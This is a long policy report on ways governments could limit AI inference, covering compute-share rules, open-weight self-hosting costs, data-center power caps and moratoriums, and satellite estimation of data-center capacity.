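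No country appears to license AI by what it is used for. Aguirre's proposed chip licenses would count the work a chip does, whatever its purpose. Among the American bills, the AI Kill Switch Act comes closest. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm. This emergency power would not set an everyday limit on how much people use AI.

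### Rules on how a company divides its computing power

Permission by user, like customer quotas, doesn't limit what an AI company does with its own models. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, would. It suggests that the US government set minimum shares for how frontier companies use their computing power. Its example figures are 70 percent for running models for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that the company publishes, which would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable.

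Suppose a company has a million chips and now uses half for customers and half for its own research:

| | Chips now | Chips under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Outside customers | 500,000 | 700,000 |
| Published safety research | Part of the other 500,000 | 250,000 |
| Research on more capable models | Most of the other 500,000 | 50,000 |

The company's research on stronger models would shrink to a small fraction of its present size, while its customers would get 40 percent more inference. The company would probably have to cut prices to sell that much more.

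The requirement to publish is meant to spare regulators from having to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, which the AI Futures Project expects to be very difficult because most projects do some of both. A company that has to publish the results and nearly all the code pays the full cost of any capability research but shares the benefits with its competitors, so it has little reason to do that research with those chips. The group would start with a low minimum, such as 5 percent, and raise it if the research turned out to be useful for safety.

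Auditors would work inside the companies, with access like a privileged employee's, and check that customers were real outsiders. A company could otherwise pay another firm to produce training data with its model and buy the data back. It could also train new models on its customers' conversations. Companies would therefore have to agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customer data.

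The group also considers a stricter version for emergencies, in which customers get 100 percent and any chips they don't need stay idle. This would in effect pause development of stronger models, though companies might stockpile training data beforehand.

The proposal also includes an option to license AI by purpose. Companies could use a model for AI research only if its training had finished at least nine months earlier, but could sell it for other purposes immediately. Auditors would have to decide which work counted as AI research, and the group thinks they could do this with some practice. That seems plausible inside a few companies whose records the auditors can read, but much less plausible for millions of anonymous customers.

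The group acknowledges that most of the extra time from fixed shares would come while models were still relatively weak, although time is more valuable later, when AI is doing much of the research and mistakes are more dangerous. It also estimates that China would catch up in about a year if American companies stopped completely, so a purely American rule would work only for a limited time. An agreement with China could last longer, but inspectors would need stronger ways to check how each side divided its computing power.

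Fixed shares also don't limit the number of chips a company can use for any purpose. If the company in the example doubled its chips to two million, it could use 100,000 for research on stronger models and would have to use at least 1.4 million for customers.

The proposal therefore works against a cap on inference, and the two address different risks. Fixed shares are meant to slow the development of AI that could escape human control, leaving more time for safety research. They would not reduce harms that grow with public use, such as mass fraud or rapid job losses, and could make them worse. A cap on customers' inference might reduce those harms, but it would free up chips that a company could use to build its next model.

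A government worried about both kinds of risk could combine the two rules. Suppose it capped the example company's customer use at 500,000 chips and still required customers to get at least 70 percent of all the chips in use. The company could then run no more than about 714,000 of its million chips, including about 36,000 for research on stronger models, and the other 286,000 would sit idle. This would in effect be a chip cap, but enforcing it would require auditors to know what every chip was doing.

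## What happens to these limits when a model can be downloaded?

A provider can enforce a quota, rate limit or license only on people who use its servers. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it on hardware they control, which is called self-hosting. Self-hosters need no account with a provider, so no provider can count their tokens, read their prompts or cut them off.

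Self-hosters can also change the model. Ansari finds that further training removes the controls a developer built into it, although controls outside the model, such as a bank asking a self-hosted agent for an ID, can survive. Some open models have few controls to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes an evaluation in which the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given.

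Many companies that use open models, however, pay a hosting firm to run them. SemiAnalysis reported in August 2026 that one host, Fireworks, served more than 40 trillion tokens a day. A government could apply quotas to Fireworks just as it could to OpenAI. When someone runs a downloaded model on rented chips, no model provider sees their tokens, but the compute provider still knows how many chips they use.

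### How far open models are behind

If open models were years behind, limits on closed ones would still affect most serious users. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a combined index. On December 3, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

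The gap hasn't shrunk steadily. It was 71 days when Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

Open models probably lag further behind closed ones in hacking than in most other work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had earlier found a lag of four to seven months for two recent models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A strict quota on the best closed models would therefore set a determined customer back by about three months for most work and about half a year for hacking.

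### American companies and Chinese models

On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open models. They found that the models are already widely used across the economy but that much of this use is hard to track. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

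The committees looked closely at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families.

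Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything, so sales figures would have shown none of this. The committees learned about it by asking the companies for documents. That works for well-known firms that answer Congress, but three companies can't show how much self-hosting happens nationwide.

### What it takes to run one copy

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. It uses only about 104 billion of them for each token, which keeps the computation down, but normally all of them have to be in the chips' memory because the next token may need different ones. At four bits, or half a byte, per parameter, they take up:

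2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which came out in July, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The two models are the same size, so hardware tests of K3 are a good guide to both. K3's files come to 1.56 terabytes, which is far too much for a consumer graphics card (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*).

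vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of a popular program for running models, gives the minimum as eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or 16 B200s. Hyperstack, a cloud company, also got K3 running on 32 of the older H100s.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips for one copy | Total memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 288 GB | 8 | 2.3 TB | About 20 |
| B200 | 180 GB | 16 | 2.9 TB | About 36 |
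| H100 | 80 GB | 32 | 2.6 TB | 32 |

The spare memory holds the model's record of each conversation. Hyperstack charges $64 an hour for its 32 chips, or about $560,000 a year. Buying them would have cost around $1 million at 2025 prices. Many companies, universities and well-funded criminal groups could afford that.

All three set-ups are larger than 16 H100-equivalents, the size at which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would require a cluster to be in a declared facility. But they are far smaller than the roughly 760 H100s at which the American rule on remote access requires a license for Chinese customers.

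### What it takes to run 10,000 agents

Agents that share one copy of a model slow each other down. The cloud company Lambda ran K3 on 16 B200s with 32 requests at a time, and each request got about 9 tokens per second. At two agents per chip, 10,000 agents would need 5,000 chips.

Better-tuned systems are much faster. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B200* measured 3,976 tokens per second per chip on coding tasks, with each user getting 50 tokens per second. This total appears to include tokens the model reads. If an agent reads 25 tokens for every one it writes, about 153 of the 3,976 are output, enough for three agents. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* lists 11,604 tokens per second per chip, at 110 per user, for the GB300, which works in racks of 72 chips.

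| Test | Tokens per second, each agent | Agents per chip | Chips for 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambda, B200 | 9 | 2 | 5,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, B200 | 50 | About 3 | About 3,300 |
| SemiAnalysis, GB300 | 110 | About 4 | About 2,500 |

The last two rows depend heavily on the assumed ratio. If agents read 100 tokens for every one they write, the number of chips nearly quadruples.

The table's figures come to between 6,000 and 11,000 H100-equivalents, which would probably cost well over $100 million. Someone who wants a few dozen agents running a leading open model can therefore buy the hardware and escape provider-based limits, but running 10,000 requires either a purchase that chip sellers would notice or renting from a cloud company that can check the customer's identity. Even 10,000 agents is a tiny fraction of the tens of millions that the world's chips could run.

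### Does the need for inference make open weights less important?

In an analysis of the shift to inference, Ord argues that open-weight models would become somewhat less useful and somewhat less worrying if models performed well only when they used a lot of computation on each task. The weights would then be a small part of the cost of using a model, and a user who got them for free would still have to pay for the chips. Stealing the weights of a closed model would be less attractive for the same reason.

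The figures for Kimi K3 support this. Millions of people could download the files, but few could run even one copy, and perhaps only large companies and governments could run thousands of agents.

Falling costs weaken the argument. At SemiAnalysis' price of $0.12 per million tokens on B200s, an agent that writes 50 tokens per second day and night, and reads 25 times as many, costs about $13 a day, and ten thousand of them would cost about $135,000 a day. Running models on newer chips costs even less. At 212 tokens per second per user, SemiAnalysis puts the cost of K3 at $0.082 per million tokens on the GB300 and $4.85 on the older H200, almost 60 times as much. The difference would probably be smaller at lower speeds, which suit the H200 better. Still, a country that can't buy the newest chips gets much less out of the same free weights.

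The models are improving too. Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored about 55 on a general index, up from about 44 for K3, although it came out only 99 days later and is no larger. Moonshot also cut the model's price by about a third. An owner of 16 B200s could get the improvement by downloading new files.

Falling costs don't change who has the advantage, though. If inference becomes ten times cheaper for everyone, a company with a thousand times as many chips as a hobbyist can still run about a thousand times as many agents. Ord's argument therefore works fairly well for large-scale uses, such as replacing a country's office workers, but less well where a small, fixed amount of AI is enough to do serious harm.

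Ord makes an exception for this second case. Someone trying to learn how to get a biological weapon needs good answers to only a few questions, and can use a lot of inference on each. Hacking can work the same way. Epoch AI found that the open model GLM 5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Limits on the scale of deployment would do little to stop an attacker who needs only one working attack.

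Small models are a further problem for the argument because their users often already own the hardware. A model with 30 billion parameters takes about 15 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, so it fits on a good consumer graphics card. Phones can run smaller ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal.

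These models are much less capable than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and most of what people do with them is harmless. But a small model can write scam messages, and if ten million people each ran one agent at home, no provider would see what those agents did. Even a chip cap would probably exempt their computers, because a government could hardly count every gaming PC. A government that limited inference nationally would have to accept some of this home use, and the amount will grow as small models and home computers improve.

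### Splitting the work across many machines

People without a cluster could try to pool their computers. Each machine would hold a few of the model's layers and pass its results to the next. Every token has to go through all the machines in order, and the next token normally can't start until the previous token is finished.

Petals, a system released in 2022, works this way over the internet. Its developers tested it with BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. Three powerful servers on a fast network produced about 1.7 tokens per second, while fourteen smaller servers spread across Europe and North America produced about 0.8.

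Kimi K3 is 16 times larger than BLOOM. Its weights alone would fill 66 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. If each card were in a different home and each step from one home to the next took 30 milliseconds, generating one token would take about two seconds. The vLLM developers got 118 tokens per second for a single user on 16 GB300s, which is more than 200 times as fast.

Speculative decoding would help. A small model predicts several tokens ahead, and the large one checks them all in one pass. In vLLM's coding tests, each pass produced about 4.7 tokens, which would bring the home network up to about 2.4 tokens per second. Speculative decoding also raised the GB300s' speed to 370 tokens per second.

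Such a network would slow each user's requests more than it would reduce total output, because while one machine processes a request, the others can work on different ones. Volunteers could therefore run many slow agents at once. But some machines would drop out mid-task, and a dishonest volunteer might read or change the data passing through their machine.

A richer operator could avoid the delay by keeping each copy of the model in one place and spreading the copies out. In Lambda's test, 16 B200s served 32 agents, so 10,000 agents would need 313 such groups. Each group could be in a different building without slowing the agents down. Each site would have about 36 H100-equivalents, few enough to be hard to find. The operator would lose the efficiency of large racks. In SemiAnalysis' tests, those racks produced about five to six times as many tokens from each GB300 as from a B200. Running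 10,000 agents therefore takes thousands of chips and the power to run them, but not necessarily a large data center.

### License terms on downloaded weights

Open-weight models usually come with a license, and some licenses have terms that depend on scale. Meta's license for Llama 3.1 requires companies to ask for separate permission if they had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. Lambda notes that Kimi K3's license has a clause on companies that sell the model as a service. The House committees found that newer Chinese licenses make some large commercial users negotiate their own agreements.

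These terms mainly protect the developer's business, but in principle a license could also limit use, for example to a billion tokens a month. The developer couldn't measure use on the user's machines, so it would have to find out about a breach some other way and then sue. This might work against a hosting company, which advertises the models it offers. It would work much less well against a company that runs a renamed model on its own servers, and hardly at all against criminals or a foreign government.

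Governments could instead stop developers from releasing weights. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The House committees say Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, which could widen the gap for users elsewhere. Neither measure would recall models that people already have. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, and anyone who has saved a copy can keep running it as long as they have the hardware.

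## Do limits on electricity or data-center capacity bound AI use?

Every AI chip needs electricity, whoever owns it and whatever it runs. A government could therefore limit AI by capping the power data centers draw, without identifying customers, counting agents or judging what people use a model for. Unlike most of those measures, a power limit would also cover a lab's private research and any large cluster that runs a downloaded model.

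In 2026 several American states and hundreds of towns and counties restricted new data centers. They acted mostly to hold down electricity bills and protect water supplies and neighborhoods, not to limit AI, but their experience gives some idea of how a power limit would work.

### Four kinds of power limit

Data-center power is usually given in megawatts (MW). One megawatt is roughly the average demand of 800 American homes.

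| Limit | Example | What can still grow |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling per site | No data center may exceed 50 MW | The number of data centers |
| National total | All data centers together may draw 20,000 MW | The computing done with each megawatt |
| Pause on construction | No new data centers for a year | Computing at existing sites |
| Annual energy cap | A site may use 438,000 megawatt-hours a year | Computing in any one month |

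The first three limit capacity, meaning how much power data centers can draw at any moment. The annual cap limits consumption, meaning how much energy they use over time. A 50 MW site that runs at full power all year uses 438,000 megawatt-hours, so the two limits are equivalent for that site. But under the annual cap, the owner could instead build a 600 MW site and run it at full power for only one month a year, with twelve times as many agents during that month. A government that feared a sudden surge of AI activity would want to cap capacity, while one that cared more about the total work AI does in a year might prefer to cap consumption.

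Consumption is easier to measure than capacity, which depends on what a site could draw, because power companies already meter consumption. A developer might promise to run a 60 MW site at 45 MW, but New York's 2026 order would still cover it. The order applies to data centers that "consume or can consume" 50 MW or more, according to Linklaters' *New York Becomes First U.S. State to Impose a Statewide Data Center* (2026).

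Owners can also get more computing from the same power by running more chips at lower speeds, since chips usually do more work per watt below their top speed. If cutting a chip's power by 30 percent slows it by 10 percent, the owner can run 43 percent more chips and get about 29 percent more total computing.

### From megawatts to chips

Epoch AI lists a data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon built for Anthropic. It has about 1.1 gigawatts (1,100 MW) of power capacity and as much computing power as roughly 700,000 H100s:

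1.1 billion watts ÷ 700,000 = about 1,600 watts per H100-equivalent

An H100 alone draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling need power too. New Carlisle uses Amazon's own chips, so its figure is only a rough guide to other sites.

At that rate, a 50 MW site holds about 32,000 H100-equivalents and a 20 MW site about 13,000. Running 10,000 agents on the open model Kimi K3 takes 6,000 to 11,000 H100-equivalents, so a site just under 50 MW could run roughly 30,000 to 50,000 agents. A cluster of 16 H100-equivalents, the draft treaty's threshold, would draw about 25 kilowatts, roughly as much as 20 homes. A threshold in megawatts therefore applies to big data centers but not to clusters of that size.

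The conversion also depends on the age of the chips. An Nvidia GB300 rack has 72 chips, equivalent to about 180 H100s, and draws around 140 kilowatts. If cooling and the rest of the building add a fifth, each H100-equivalent needs about 930 watts, and a 50 MW site could hold 54,000 of them.

### Why a fixed cap loosens every year

Each generation of chips does more computing per watt. These are the figures for three of Nvidia's chips at 16-bit precision:

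| Chip | Year announced | Trillion operations per second | Watts | Trillion operations per second, per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 400 | 0.78 |
| H100 | 2022 | 990 | 700 | 1.41 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 1,000 | 2.25 |

Efficiency nearly tripled in four years, which is about 30 percent a year. To keep computing power constant, a government would have to shrink the cap at the same rate:

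cap after n years = starting cap ÷ 1.3ⁿ

| Years from now | H100-equivalents in a fixed 50 MW | Cap that holds the site at 32,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 50 MW |
| 1 | 42,000 | 38 MW |
| 2 | 54,000 | 30 MW |
| 3 | 70,000 | 23 MW |
| 5 | 119,000 | 13 MW |

If chip efficiency grew by 30 percent a year, the electricity limit would have to fall by about 23 percent every year to hold computing power constant. An owner who kept the same chips would have to switch off nearly a quarter of them each year, so in practice the schedule would force owners to keep buying new ones. The government would also have to guess the rate of efficiency growth in advance. If it planned for 30 percent and efficiency grew by 50 percent a year, computing power would double in five years despite the cuts.

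Even the shrinking cap holds only computing power constant, and people are also getting more AI from each unit of computing. The GB300, which served about 40 times as many coding agents per chip as the older H200, draws only about twice the power. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Some of that fall comes from cheaper hardware rather than lower electricity use. But if the electricity needed for a given answer fell by only two-thirds a year, the cap would have to shrink at the same rate to keep the number of answers constant.

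A power cap also has no effect if companies run out of chips before they run out of power. Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, forecast that the world will add more than 50 gigawatts of data centers in 2027, about as much as it had built in total by the end of 2024. They think memory and processor chips could replace power as the main constraint in 2027 or 2028. If that happens, a cap would limit AI use only if it were set well below the power already available.

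### New York, Texas and Oregon

On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state to pause large data centers statewide. Her order stops the state's environmental agency from issuing discretionary permits to data centers of 50 MW or more until officials finish studying the industry's effects. Hochul expected this to take about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order sets no deadline.

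The order leaves a lot alone:

- the more than 130 data centers that already operate in the state
- projects whose applications the agency had accepted as complete before July 14
- projects that need only local approval, such as zoning and building permits
- data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain kinds of research

New York's legislature had passed a bill with a lower threshold of 20 MW, but Hochul hadn't signed it. Foley & Lardner note that a developer who designs a site to fit under 50 MW may therefore still face a stricter rule later. Maine nearly acted before New York. In April its governor vetoed an 18-month pause on data centers above 20 MW after lawmakers refused to exempt a project in the town of Jay, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026).

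Texas went further for a shorter time. In August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center seeking to connect to the grid and paused new connections during the audit. On September 21, he told the state's environmental regulator to stop approving permits for data centers. Public Citizen (2026), a campaign group, had argued in August that a true moratorium would also stop construction, land purchases, zoning changes and tax breaks.

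The regulator didn't fully carry out even the narrower order, because its automated system kept issuing construction permits for about a month. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reported that Public Citizen and the FracTracker Alliance had found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order. The regulator then suspended the permits and shut down its electronic filing system, so applicants had to file on paper.

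Abbott lost the election on November 3. Ten days later his office told the regulator that grid officials had finished gathering information, and the regulator resumed reviewing permits (The Gilmer Mirror, 2026, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*). The grid operator's full findings weren't due until December 10. One of the first approvals went to a $24 billion SpaceX data center with its own 750 MW gas plant (Hawking, 2026, *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition*). Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January, has promised a new moratorium until the legislature passes stronger rules.

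Oregon had already barred data centers from state land. On October 9, it also froze air and water-discharge permits for data centers until July 1, 2027. DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* called the freeze a de facto moratorium.

Most restrictions are local, and counts of them vary widely. Korolov (2026), in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*, cited a tracker that listed 127 jurisdictions besides New York State in August. Burke, in *Data Center Bans Top 500 as New York, Texas Join Pushback*, put the number above 500. According to E&E News' *Coming to a county near you*, most local moratoriums are pauses while officials write standards, so "ban" often overstates them.

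### How much the pauses have held up

According to a widely repeated estimate, more than 300 local data center bans are delaying only three US projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, while the industry expects to open 38 gigawatts in 2027. The estimate came from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the industry, which posted it on X on October 17 and credited its analyst Maya Barkin. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reported it the next day.

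In an earlier version published in September, SemiAnalysis found delays for 1.5 of the roughly 20 gigawatts planned in restricted areas, according to *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026). The estimate then rose by half in about a month. The analysts had gone through the projects one by one and found that most had legal protection from the new rules or wouldn't need the blocked approval until after the pause ended.

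That method seems sensible, but the result is easy to misread. The 2.3 gigawatts are about 6 percent of the capacity expected in 2027 but 11 percent of the 21 gigawatts planned in places with a moratorium. The estimate leaves out the Texas permit pause and can't include projects that developers never proposed because they expected a ban. Although 2.3 gigawatts is small by the industry's standards, it would power about 1.5 million H100-equivalents at New Carlisle's rate.

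Korolov, however, cites Data Center Watch's finding that developers had at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. That count doesn't appear to be limited to places with a moratorium. Projects also run late for ordinary reasons. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due to open in 2025 ran late, before most of the bans existed.

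The effect of a pause depends heavily on how long it lasts. Builders had already started on about three-quarters of the capacity due in the 20 leading states in 2027, so a new pause can't affect it much. Barkin and colleagues expect the United States to add 62 gigawatts in 2028. Builders had not started on most of it, and nearly 30 percent of it is in Texas. Barkin and colleagues thought a Texas freeze that ended in December would be a fairly short interruption. If Hinojosa's moratorium lasts through the legislative session, which ends on May 31, it could disrupt the 2028 plans much more.

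### What happened in Singapore, Ireland and the Netherlands

Singapore's pause on new data centers limited the computing on its own territory, but probably not the computing that its people and companies could use. It stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because they were using so much of its electricity. It ended the pause in 2022, and the next year let four operators build about 80 MW in total. Meanwhile, developers built in the neighboring Malaysian state of Johor, which grew from a minor location into one of the fastest-growing data-center markets in Southeast Asia.

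Ireland's grid operator effectively stopped new data-center connections around Dublin in 2021. Data centers' share of the country's metered electricity still rose from 14 percent that year to 22 percent in 2024, largely because companies with existing contracts kept filling their buildings. Some developers also asked for gas connections to generate their own power. In December 2025 the energy regulator adopted a policy that lets new data centers connect if they provide enough generation or storage.

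Amsterdam and the neighboring municipality of Haarlemmermeer paused new data centers for a year in 2019, then allowed limited growth in chosen areas. In 2022 the Dutch government restricted the largest sites nationwide to a few locations. The rule applies only to data centers that both cover more than 10 hectares and have a connection of at least 70 MW, so a developer who packs AI chips tightly onto 9 hectares can go above 70 MW without falling under the rule.

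Inference moves across borders particularly easily. A chatbot takes seconds to write an answer, while a signal crosses Europe in a few hundredths of a second, so users in Dublin would hardly notice if their requests went to Norway. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* argues that the slower construction caused by the American pauses won't stop the overall demand for computing. A local cap therefore mostly determines where AI runs. A national cap would limit total use only if the country also limited the AI services it buys from abroad, or if other countries had caps too.

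### Private power plants, small sites and shared buildings

A limit on grid connections doesn't limit power if a data center can generate its own. According to a post by the American College of Environmental Lawyers, attempts to control big electricity users in Texas pushed developers off the grid. Nearly half the gas-plant capacity now proposed in the state would serve data centers directly. The federal government encourages this too. In March 2026, technology companies signed pledges with the White House to buy, bring or build their own power so that households wouldn't pay for it. To limit AI, a cap would have to count private power plants as well as grid connections.

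Developers can also stay under a threshold by building more, smaller sites. A company could spread New Carlisle's 1.1 gigawatts over 23 sites of less than 50 megawatts each. Splitting capacity this way would hinder training but hardly affect inference. A regulator that added up the capacity of each company's sites would have to trace subsidiaries and landlords, as with customer quotas.

Texas air-pollution permits show how the tactic can work. In Abilene, the developers of Stargate, a huge data-center campus, built 10 gas turbines and 62 backup diesel generators, then applied to add 41 more turbines and 18 more generators. According to The Texas Tribune, the campus "started out small" on paper and used permits meant for minor polluters. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used* found that at least 38 Texas data centers had received such permits since 2024. These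 thresholds apply to pollution, but a developer could avoid a power threshold in the same way.

A bigger gap in any rule about new data centers is that owners can convert existing ones to AI. Many data centers host websites, bank records and video alongside AI. If a 50 MW site uses a fifth of its power for AI, it can run about 6,400 H100-equivalents. If the owner moves the other work elsewhere and can upgrade the cooling, the same site could run 32,000 without drawing any more power. Since 2024, the bitcoin-mining company Core Scientific has refitted several of its sites to hold AI chips for the cloud company CoreWeave. A ban on new power connections wouldn't have prevented this, because the sites were already connected.

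In theory, a cap on the power used for AI alone would avoid the problem. It would require separate meters for AI equipment, and someone would have to decide what counts as AI. The same chips can run a recommendation system one hour and a chatbot the next. New York's exemptions also depend on how uses are classified. If "mainly" medical means more than half, a hospital group could use 60 percent of a large data center for patient records and rent the rest to an AI company.

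### Simple to run, but blunt

A power cap is attractive because the regulator needs to know so little. Power companies already measure how much electricity each large customer uses, and they have good reason to measure it accurately because they bill for it. An AI company's own token counts are much harder to trust. Large data centers are also hard to hide.

A government that set a national total would also have to decide who gets the power. It could auction shares, as the European Union does with carbon emission permits. It would then know the total exactly, but the richest companies would buy the largest shares.

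That is also why critics find a cap too blunt. Like a chip cap, it applies regardless of what the computing is for, and it also restricts payroll systems and online shops that have nothing to do with advanced AI. Computing costs more when it is scarce, and a leading AI lab can probably outbid a hospital for it. A government could exempt hospitals, but each exemption would make the cap less simple, because the government would have to judge what each data center is for, as it would under a license based on use.

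Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a nationwide pause on data-center construction. When New York acted, Sanders cited AI's effects on the economy, privacy and children's mental health, along with "existential threats", as reasons to slow down, according to *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026). Representative Josh Gottheimer, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, replied that a blanket moratorium would hand AI over to China.

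China could also agree to a cap, but equal caps in megawatts wouldn't give both countries equal computing power. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's largest AI system used about 2.3 times as much power per operation as Nvidia's comparable rack. With 10 gigawatts each, a country using Huawei's system would get less than half as much computing power as one using Nvidia's. Negotiators could allow more power for less efficient chips, but inspectors would then have to find out which chips were in each data center.

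## What can one state see of another's AI capacity from outside?

The United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's missile silos from space for decades, and their START treaty barred each from interfering with the other's satellites. Wasil and colleagues (2024) suggest a similar commitment for AI in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. Satellites can look for data centers without a treaty, but they would be more effective if states agreed not to interfere with them.

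Private groups now publish estimates of AI capacity. The best-documented example is Epoch AI's AI Data Centers hub, launched in November 2025 as Frontier Data Centers. Its analysts estimate the power and computing capacity of large sites from commercial satellite images, permits and company statements. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the hub covered about 46 percent of the world's AI computing power on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Intelligence agencies have sharper cameras and secret sources, so they can presumably see more.

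### Recognizing a data center from above

In a satellite photo, a data center looks much like a warehouse, with a big footprint and a flat, pale roof. Epoch AI looks for three things that warehouses and factories rarely have together:

- cooling units, usually rectangular boxes with fans on top, on the roof or around the building
- rows of backup generators, mostly diesel
- a substation, which connects the site to the grid

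Analysts usually need a tip to find a data center in satellite images. In one case, analysts read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, and searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They found some large buildings and recognized the design from an Amazon site in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns that even very large data centers may be too generic to find without knowing roughly where they are.

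Once analysts know a data center's location, they can easily follow its construction. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, at ten meters per pixel, show when builders clear land and put on roofs. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and that the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August.

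### From fans to megawatts to chips

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the building has to get rid of it. The cooling equipment therefore shows roughly how much power the chips can draw. Epoch AI works from one to the other like this:

1. Identify the type of cooling unit and count the units and their fans. This takes images with pixels of about 30 centimeters or less.
2. Estimate how much heat each unit can remove from its size and its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products.
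3. Multiply by the number of units, then subtract a share for heat from other equipment. The result is the IT power, meaning the most that the servers and network can draw.
4. Work out which chips are probably inside from who owns them and what that company was buying about three months earlier.
5. Divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network.

For many chips, the last step uses this formula:

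number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × 1.74)

If a site has 100 MW of IT power and each chip draws 1,000 watts, it can hold about 57,000 chips.

| Step | How far off it can be | A case where someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the cooling type | Very far | Microsoft's Fairwater site came out at an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts because analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers |
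| Fans to cooling capacity | Up to twofold either way, judging by product specifications | A Google building in Omaha came out at 210.5 MW, and the flow rate in its permit implies about 212 MW |
| Cooling capacity to IT power | Within a factor of 1.4 in 80 percent of cases | Where other evidence existed, estimates were 77 to 118 percent of the reference figure |
| IT power to chips | Depends on the guess about chip type | Some owners disclose their chips |

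The range of 77 to 118 percent probably slightly overstates the method's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted the cooling model partly to fit those reference figures. Errors at a new site could be larger. The Federation of American Scientists reports a range of 200 to 500 MW for xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, where the published figure was 300 MW.

Combining several sources can give a better estimate. Epoch AI had six estimates of the power for each building at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

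Analysts can also roughly estimate a site's power supply from the size of its substations. At Colossus, the local utility had labeled one planned substation as 150 MW on a satellite image. A third substation on the site looked about the same size, so the Federation of American Scientists inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. The utility's announcement of another 150 MW broadly confirmed this, but it came out before the image used in the analysis, so this wasn't a blind test.

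The step from power to chips is the weakest. These are Epoch AI's estimates for three sites, with the last column worked out from the other two:

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Watts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Omaha | 237 MW | 199,000 | About 1,200 |
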